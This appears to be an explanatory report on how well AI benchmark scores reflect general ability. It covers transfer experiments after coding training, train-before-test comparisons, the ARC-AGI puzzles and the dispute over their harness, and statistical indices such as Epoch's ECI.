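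The researchers also trained copies of two Qwen models themselves, so that they knew exactly what the training had covered. They used 3,180 other Django methods and trained a separate copy of each model for each of the three tasks. All six copies improved on the task they were trained for, by 5 to 23 points. Scores on the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. For example, training on completion raised the larger model's completion score by 14.5 points but lowered its repair score by 22.8.

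Training on repair raised both models' scores on method generation, by 5.0 and 2.8 points. Both tasks require the model to write a whole method, so a little transfer between them is plausible. The researchers used a standard training recipe and did not try to find the best one. A developer who trained on a mix of tasks might have avoided many of the losses.

These results are good evidence that when a small model has had extra training on SWE-bench-style tasks, a gain on SWE-bench should not be treated as a gain in general coding ability. They apply less clearly to the leading commercial models, which train on a much wider range of work. Shibaev and colleagues gave their Django tasks to several of those models to check that the tasks were solvable. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points on generation, 13 on completion and 18 on repair. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points on completion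 but scored 7 points lower on repair. These comparisons show that a new generation of models can improve on several coding tasks at once, but they are not transfer tests, because nobody outside the companies knows how the models' training differed.

### Broader gains from reinforcement learning

DeepSWE-Preview was the only one of the seven models to improve on three of the four other tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that the model was also trained by reinforcement learning (RL) alone. Small gains in one model are weak evidence, but two larger experiments suggest that gains from RL can transfer better than gains from supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples.

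*SWE-RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters only on fixing software issues. The reward was higher the more closely the model's change resembled the one the project's programmers had made. For comparison, a second copy received supervised training on fixes for similar issues, along with general coding and conversation data. The RL copy matched or beat the original model on all the other tests reported. Its score for predicting a program's output rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, although the supervised copy reached almost the same figure. On practical programming with software libraries, the RL copy's score stayed level, while the supervised copy's fell by 3 to 5 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, hardly changed for either copy.

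The most surprising result was in mathematics, which the training had not included. The RL copy scored 73.7% on MATH, against 63.2% for the original. However, the grader required a particular format for the final answer, and only the RL copy used it consistently. When the researchers accepted a second common format, the original's score rose to 70.9%. That left a gain of 2.8 points, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent transfer came from better compliance with the grader's format.

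Mehta and colleagues trained a much larger model, Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, with RL on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 involved changing existing software and 700 involved working at a command line. For a change to existing software, the reward was the share of requested features that worked, but it fell to zero if the change broke anything that had worked before. A solution with 3 of 12 features working would score 0.25, and one with all 12 working would score zero if it broke an existing function.

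They then tested the model on six outside benchmarks, and its score rose on every one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Some of the rises are small in absolute terms. On SWE-Marathon, which sets software projects lasting many hours, the model went from solving one task to solving five. But together the rises are too consistent to be chance. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected their training tasks, and two of the tests used harnesses the model had never trained in. The researchers had also chosen in advance which version of the model to test, so they could not pick one that happened to score well.

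The model's failed attempts help explain why so little training had such a large effect. Before this training, the model's typical failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. It usually left out one requirement or checked only the cases its code already handled. When a benchmark gives no credit for almost complete solutions, a model that becomes slightly more thorough will score much higher. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had learnt a way of finishing work.

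This conflicts less with the Django results than it first appears to. Mehta and colleagues tested agents on other agents' work, whereas Shibaev and colleagues took away the agent's tools. A habit of checking requirements is useful on every long software task but does little for a model that must complete half a method in one reply. The starting models were also very different. Kimi was already a capable agent, while the Qwen models could barely operate as agents.

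All six benchmarks cover software or command-line work, so the experiment can't show whether the model improved at medicine or became worse at translation. An earlier experiment by the same group provides better evidence of distant transfer. Training on long office tasks that included no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers work for Surge, which supplied the training tasks for the Kimi experiment and has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks are worth buying.

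### Giving every model the same practice

A transfer test requires a copy of the model from before the training in question, which companies seldom release. Outsiders can instead compare finished models using Hardt's method, which gives every model the same training on the test task to try to cancel out differences in how much they were already trained for it.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried it on 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it. Around that time developers had begun to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. To compare the two groups fairly, they fitted accuracy A to the formula

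A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the compute used in pretraining, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point where models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones pretrained with the same compute.

Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, and the remaining lead was small and could have been due to chance. Models trained with more computing power still did better, so the extra training did not simply make all models equal.

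The researchers also found that the newer models' lead on MMLU depended on its format, which normally lists four lettered answers and has the model choose one. When the researchers instead left out the options and measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models had no significant lead. Two other benchmarks, one of school science and one of common sense, normally use this second method, and the newer models had no lead on them until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. The newer models were therefore better at answering multiple-choice questions, but their lead did not necessarily reflect greater knowledge.

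The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because equal scores after equal practice show only that practice could account for the newer models' lead. The older models may already have had the mathematical ability and needed only to learn the style of the test. But the 600,000 worked problems could also have taught them mathematics that the newer models had learnt during pretraining. In that case the newer models were better at school mathematics at release, and someone who wanted help with arithmetic would have been right to choose them.

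The adjustment moved models by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 in the GSM8K rankings, and moved one by 21. It also reduced progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy available for a given amount of computing, to about a sixth of its original size. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) later recommended making this kind of adjustment a standard part of benchmarking, because it makes rankings on different benchmarks agree more closely.

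The choice of practice material can distort the comparison. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave one small model 1,000 practice problems from each of several collections, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by over 16% depending on the collection. They developed a method that needs almost no practice material. The model first trains by RL on a single solved problem. It then answers each test question many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer, without using the answer key.

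Wang and Heckel applied this to a mathematics model with seven billion parameters and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. Before the extra practice, the improved versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the difference almost disappeared. A model cannot learn much mathematics from one solved problem, so this result suggests more strongly than the GSM8K one that the original already had most of the ability. The improved versions are still useful because they solve problems reliably without any preparation.

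But a version that had learnt from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept its lead after the practice. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a much stronger model can really improve reasoning. Their comparison of original and improved versions covers only small models and mathematics, and neither they nor Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

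### Puzzles meant to resist practice

A different approach is to build a test on which practice should help little. François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs them. All three versions use abstract puzzles made of coloured squares, which require no language or factual knowledge.

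| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few examples | Infer and combine several rules | Learn an unexplained game by playing it |
| Early result | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 0.5% (best commercial model at launch) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

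Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. Official scores come from puzzles the foundation keeps private. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The test remained hard for AI systems for about five years, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program in the 2020 contest tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly, even as they improved quickly on other benchmarks. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters to each new puzzle before answering. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then became the first general-purpose models to make large gains.

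ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, so people took about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. It remained difficult for AI systems for little more than a year. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% using a small model trained on artificial puzzles, and by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The foundation believes that practice had inflated the scores on both tests, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. Once a model has trained on millions of these, a private test puzzle will probably resemble some it has seen. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning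 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much that knowledge raised its score. The model may also have learned the colours from public ARC puzzles, which have been on the web since 2019.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version replaced puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation published only 25 games, as a demonstration, and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

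The score depends on how quickly the player learns. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Because of the squaring, a model can finish many levels and still have a low score, so the scores exaggerate the difference between a slow learner and a quick one.

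The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it, so the figure doesn't mean that an average person finishes every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

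At launch, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best verified score was only 1.5% at the end of June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. On 2 September, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9%.

### The dispute over the adapter

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it had good evidence for its decision to exclude special harnesses from the official results. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while working with three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concluded that the harness contained human ideas that suited some games, and that scores achieved with it did not measure the model's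 ability in unfamiliar ones.

In July, OpenAI raised a different problem with the official harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. When the record of a game grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the private reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

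These settings contain no advice about games, so the evidence against the Duke harness does not apply to them. They also make the test more like the one people took, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. But each company designs such features for its own models, so a comparison that uses them no longer tests every model under the same conditions.

ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in both ways, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The difference was far larger at low reasoning effort, 17.5% against 98.0%, perhaps because having to start again at each move hurts a model's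 performance more when it thinks only briefly.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's contribution. Astra was far ahead of Sol with both the foundation's common harness and OpenAI's settings. It scored 55 points more than Sol in the common harness, and Sol reached only 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, on the easier public games.

The criticism is fairer when applied to OpenAI's presentation. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with different settings. A reader who missed the footnote would have seen a gain of 92 points, when the like-for-like gain was 55. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

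### What the ARC Prize team concluded

The foundation called Astra's result a "step-function change" in the abilities of leading models. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it solved.

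Astra's notes gave some indication of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game. An entry such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a planned sequence of moves for two coloured mechanisms. Such notes are evidence that the model was working out the rules of a particular game, because a player trying moves at random would not need them.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI said at the launch that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. The foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and are much simpler than the real world.

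The score also leaves out cost and prior experience, which both matter for learning efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The score counts the actions a model takes in a new game but not the games it may have practised on during training, and Chollet's definition requires counting both. A model trained on thousands of invented games of this type would also learn a new one in few actions. Outsiders can't check whether Astra was trained this way, because OpenAI keeps its training data private.

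By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Models from other companies had caught up on the older puzzles but not on ARC-AGI-3's games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that drop comes from the squared scoring, and the harness may account for some of it. Even so, a buyer who took its ARC-AGI-2 score as a measure of general learning ability would have badly misjudged how it would do in an unfamiliar game.

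## Combining many benchmarks into one measure of capability

Most benchmarks agree with each other much better than successive versions of ARC-AGI, where a model can do well on one version and fail at the next. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models tested on them. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

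This agreement has several possible causes. Almost every benchmark requires a model to understand a question, follow instructions and keep track of several steps, so a model that improves at these skills will score higher on nearly all of them. Larger models trained on more text learn more about most subjects, and newer models benefit from better data and methods. Developers also work to raise scores on many benchmarks at the same time. High scores on many benchmarks are evidence of ability on untested tasks if shared skills explain most of the agreement, but much weaker evidence if developers have worked through a long list of tests.

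### Extracting a general factor

To find a general factor, researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate, and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Principal component analysis then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. If the weights are all positive and similar in size, this sum is close to an ordinary average.

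The arithmetic is simple when every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. The plain sum of 12 rescaled scores has a variance of 12 + 12 × 11 × r, because each test contributes its own variance of 1 and each pair contributes r twice. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so each test gets a weight of 1/√12. This divides the variance by 12 and leaves 1 + 11r. The 12 tests have a total variance of 12, so the first component's share of it is

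(1 + 11r)/12.

Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks on the July 2026 leaderboard, where the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. If r is 0.79, the calculated share is 9.69/12, or 81%. The two percentages probably differ because Zhu's average uses rank correlations, while the component is calculated from ordinary ones.

Researchers use parallel analysis to check whether a component is larger than chance would produce, since even a table of random numbers has a largest component. They generate many random tables of the same shape and keep a real component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95% of them. Only the first component passed in Zhu's analysis. Its variance was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79, while the second component's variance was 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57.

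Factor analysis is a closely related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. In its simplest form, each rescaled test score equals the general factor multiplied by that test's loading, plus a part specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A researcher sees only the correlations but can calculate the loadings from them. For example, 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 is 0.81, the square of the first test's loading. With more tests, no single factor will fit all the correlations exactly, and a large misfit suggests that the tests share more than one ability.

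### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These methods work best when every model has a score on every benchmark, which is seldom the case. Only 96 of the 548 model configurations on Zhu's leaderboard had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Models released a few years apart may also have no informative test in common, because old tests become too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the difficulty of the tests together with the capability of the models. Google DeepMind funded the work, and some of its researchers took part. Epoch AI uses the method to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. The formula is

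score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The function σ is an S-curve that keeps scores between 0% and 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the bottom of the curve is near 25%, the score from guessing.

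The table shows two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Score on an easier test (difficulty 150) | Score on a harder test (difficulty 165) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 5% |
| 155 | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% |
| 165 | 95% | 50% |

Each row is five points of capability above the last. On the easier test, the step from 155 to 160 adds 15 percentage points, and the step from 160 to 165 adds only 7. Someone who followed only that test would conclude that progress was slowing. On the harder test, the same two steps add 15 and 23 points, so progress seems to speed up.

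The table also shows how the method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 73% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. If the slopes are known, those two scores imply that the tests are 15 points apart in difficulty. Model B takes only the harder test and scores 50%, so its capability is 165. Model C takes only the easier test and scores 88%, so its capability is 160. The method therefore rates B above C, although C has the higher score. The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, from about 40 benchmarks and, in the original study, about 200 models.

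Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model in its index. Many of these results already exist, which makes the index cheap to produce, but some come from developers, who may have published only the flattering ones. To reduce this bias, Epoch runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, where results appear whether or not they favour the developer.

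Combining tests protects well against a developer tuning a model for one of them. Suppose a model with a capability of 155 has taken ten tests like the easier one in the table. Its developer tunes it for one test, raising its score there from 73% to 88%, as if its capability were 160. If all tests count equally, the index rises by about half a point, compared with about 1.25 points if there were only four tests. But if the developer tunes the model for all ten, the index rises by the full five points, and the scores are the same as if the model had become more capable in general.

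Epoch acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models for this reason. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models are behind the best closed ones.

The formula also determines what a point on the scale means. Epoch calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a ten-point rise always multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same amount, but equal rises need not represent equal increases in intelligence. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about IQ, where modelling assumptions also set the size of the intervals, so going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase as going from 85 to 100.

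This matters little for deciding which of two models is better, since stretching part of the scale would leave their order unchanged, but it matters more for claims about the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues propose using the index to give early warning of an acceleration, for example if AI begins to automate AI research. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months. But progress that accelerates on this scale could be steady on another scale that puts the models in the same order.

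### ECI scores in 2026

Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates the other scores from benchmark results and re-estimates them whenever it adds results, so any quoted score needs the date of its estimate. The following values come from an estimate that covers models released up to August 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
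| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

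The best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Other models had improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, Fable 5's lead of 1.4 points over GPT-5.6 Sol equals about five weeks of progress. The two models' intervals overlap almost completely, so it is unclear from the data which is more capable. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a much wider interval, from 140.5 to 157.8, which covers more than a year of progress.

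OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it an ECI of 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. By 11 November, Epoch's newsletter listed Astra at 169 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. Astra's three extra points presumably came from new test results and a new estimate of the scale. Subtracting Astra's September score from Fable 5.2's November score gives a lead of eight points, but the lead in November was five.

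Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general index. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but its software score of 164 was lower than Fable 5.1's 167. A buyer who wanted a programming model and looked only at the general index would have chosen Astra, though the two models were close in software.

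### One main dimension and a little more

Ilić and Gignac provided early large-scale evidence that language models' test scores share a single common factor. Across their 591 models, the average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73. If all the correlations were equal, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance in scores. The same calculation for human test scores, which have average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50, would give 50% to 54%.

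The pattern is therefore stronger in language models than in people, but this may only be because the models differ more from each other, and it does not mean that they are more generally intelligent. If psychologists tested children aged 5 to 15 together, they would find higher correlations between tests than among ten-year-olds alone, because the oldest children would beat the youngest on every test. Ilić and Gignac's factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters. Size therefore accounted for roughly a third of the variation, and they concluded that other characteristics must also be involved.

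Researchers disagree about how many further factors exist, partly because they use different rules for deciding how many to keep. Zhu cites a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, and a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The second study's rule tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis does.

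Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the common dimensions in scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the resources used to train it. Scaling laws were originally developed to predict how well a model guesses the next word, which is measured separately from benchmark performance. Ruan and colleagues replaced size with a few principal components calculated from each model's scores on standard benchmarks. They then fitted a curve relating these components to performance on a new task, and used it to predict how other models would do. The predictions worked even for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, so standard benchmark scores helped predict performance on a rather different kind of work.

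Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the main dimension doesn't explain. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar results. The first component explained about half the variance. It gave positive weight to graduate science questions, competition mathematics, programming and games, with the largest weights all between about 0.2 and 0.3.

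Only one other component was large enough to be worth interpreting, and it was on the borderline of what chance could produce. It gave positive weight to tests of agents that use a computer or do office tasks, and negative weight to video questions, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The author could not see what these had in common until a colleague recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

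Epoch thinks this reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents. The models in that list date from 2024 and 2025, but the domain scores from September 2026 show a similar division, with Fable 5.1 relatively strong in software and GPT-6 Astra in mathematics. If all progress came from one underlying ability, a company's priorities would have little effect on what its models were good at.

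### Size and release date behind the factor

A factor common to every test may still reflect something simpler than intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it largely measures model size. Kearns used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. According to Zhu's summary, an ordinary factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and closely followed the number of parameters. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that a scaling law would predict from the model's size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

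Kearns therefore criticises both usual approaches. Factor analysis treats ability as the only cause of the shared pattern and ignores size, so the ability it finds is mostly size. Ruan and colleagues' method has the same problem. It also ignores measurement error, so oddities of particular tests become part of the ability estimates. Kearns instead proposes a model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn produce the test scores with some error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after Kearns adjusted for its complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the components did.

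This is a good argument against treating the factor as a mysterious essence of intelligence, but it does not show that the factor is an illusion. Older children do better than younger ones on nearly every school test because they know more, and larger language models may similarly score higher because their size gives them a general capability. Kearns's result does undermine using the factor to compare models of similar size, since much of the agreement between tests came from comparing large models with small ones. Even after accounting for size, a correlation of 0.48 remained, about the average between human cognitive tests.

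Release date can produce the same effect. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark with results from a long period will tend to correlate with others. Suppose 12 abilities have nothing in common except that they all improve over time, and release date accounts for half the variance in each. Every pair will then have a correlation of √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5, and release date alone will produce a first component that accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12, or 54%, of the variance.

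Zhu tested for this on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, using release date as a proxy for model size because companies no longer publish the size of most leading models. In a three-factor analysis, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in scores on that factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date could predict, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%.

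Before the analysis, Zhu set a fall of 15 points as the threshold for calling the effect large, and the actual fall was 14.9. The threshold matters less than the uncertainty, because the 95% interval ran from −5 to 33 points. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24 points. The factor is clearly tied closely to date, but 96 configurations are too few to show how much of it would remain after adjusting for date. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since developers improve their models over time.

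A general index is good at distinguishing this year's models from those of two years ago, but few buyers need help with that comparison. Buyers choosing between models released in the same month need to know how informative the index is for models of the same age, and they would benefit from looking at individual benchmarks close to their own work.

### Predicting a test from the others

A useful index should predict results that did not go into it. Zhu tested this on four benchmarks intended to represent paid work, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench. Zhu removed one at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The predictions were for configurations that had not been used to fit the statistical method.

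| What Zhu used to predict the missing scores | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale only | 46% |
| A plain average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

The average of the other tests was a far better predictor than date and scale, so it must have carried information beyond a model's release date and size. This is the strongest evidence in Zhu's data for a general index. If each benchmark measured only its own narrow skill and the steady improvement of the field, knowing the other 11 scores would have added little to knowing the date.

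Three factors did slightly better still, cutting the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, or about 9%. The improvement was too consistent to be chance for three of the four work benchmarks, and it also appeared in seven of the eight others, which cover academic knowledge, scientific coding and similar subjects. So a single number loses some of the information in the tests, and not only in tests of paid work.

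A second factor can improve predictions even though parallel analysis found only one factor worth keeping, because the two methods set different standards. To pass parallel analysis, a second factor has to be larger than almost anything random data would produce, which is a demanding requirement with 96 configurations. A weak second ability can easily fall short of that and still add the small amount of information needed to improve a prediction.

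However, the advantage of three factors depends on the statistical method. Zhu found it with methods that add up weighted scores, which gave the most accurate predictions. Methods that split the models into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions predicted less accurately, and with them the single average did better than the three factors. Zhu also chose to explore three factors even though none of the rules for counting factors had indicated that number.

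The 77% figure is encouraging, but the test conditions favoured the method. When Zhu removed one work benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the method could use scores on similar tests. Zhu notes that removing all four at once would have been a stricter test. The data also include the same model at several levels of reasoning effort, so the method sometimes had scores from a configuration very similar to the one it was predicting. To check whether this explained the advantage of three factors, Zhu repeated that comparison on 89 distinct models and found almost the same improvement.

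### From a factor to general intelligence

Epoch describes two possible worlds in which the benchmark scores would look much the same, so these results do not establish that language models have a general intelligence or that the ECI measures it. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer can improve a model only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, a model can have many separate abilities, and improving each one requires its own work, which developers do because customers want all of them.

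Correlations between scores cannot show whether one general ability raises all of them or whether some companies simply spend more on every skill. In a hypothetical case, there are 12 unrelated skills, and practising one never helps with another. Every company divides its budget equally among them, but some companies have much larger budgets. If budget accounts for 79% of the variance in each skill and luck accounts for the rest, every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.79 and the first principal component holds 81% of the variance. One general ability that accounted for 79% of the variance in every score would produce exactly the same correlations.

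The history of AI includes examples of both worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learnt to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on training environments for particular industries, although such training could also generalise well.

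Transfer tests are more informative because researchers change one model's training and observe the effect. The results fall between every skill needing its own practice and a single ability governing everything. Kimi K2.7 Code improved on six outside software benchmarks, which would be surprising if skills were entirely separate. But the Qwen models trained for SWE-bench often got worse at completing and repairing code, and that would be unlikely if all these skills depended on one ability.

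Another way to find out, Epoch suggests, is to give models an unusual test that none of them has trained for and see whether the general index predicts the results. But only the developers know what is in the training data, so outsiders can't tell which tests are unusual. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would make the index look worse than it is.

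Even if the deep world turns out to be the real one, a general factor would still only describe differences between models, not how any one model produces its answers. If every model gained the same new ability, the factor would not change, because the models would still differ in the same ways. A strong factor also doesn't imply that improving one model's mathematics will improve its legal advice. In a group of cars, top speed and seat quality may go together because expensive cars have more of both, but tuning a car's engine doesn't make its seats more comfortable.

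The factor also reflects only the abilities that the benchmarks test. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, not yet saturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible, but developers have reason to optimise for widely used benchmarks. The ECI leaves out rankings based on users' votes because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Zhu left out the only test in the collection that used images because too few models had taken it. An ability that no benchmark measures, such as noticing three weeks into a project that its goal is wrong, cannot affect either result.

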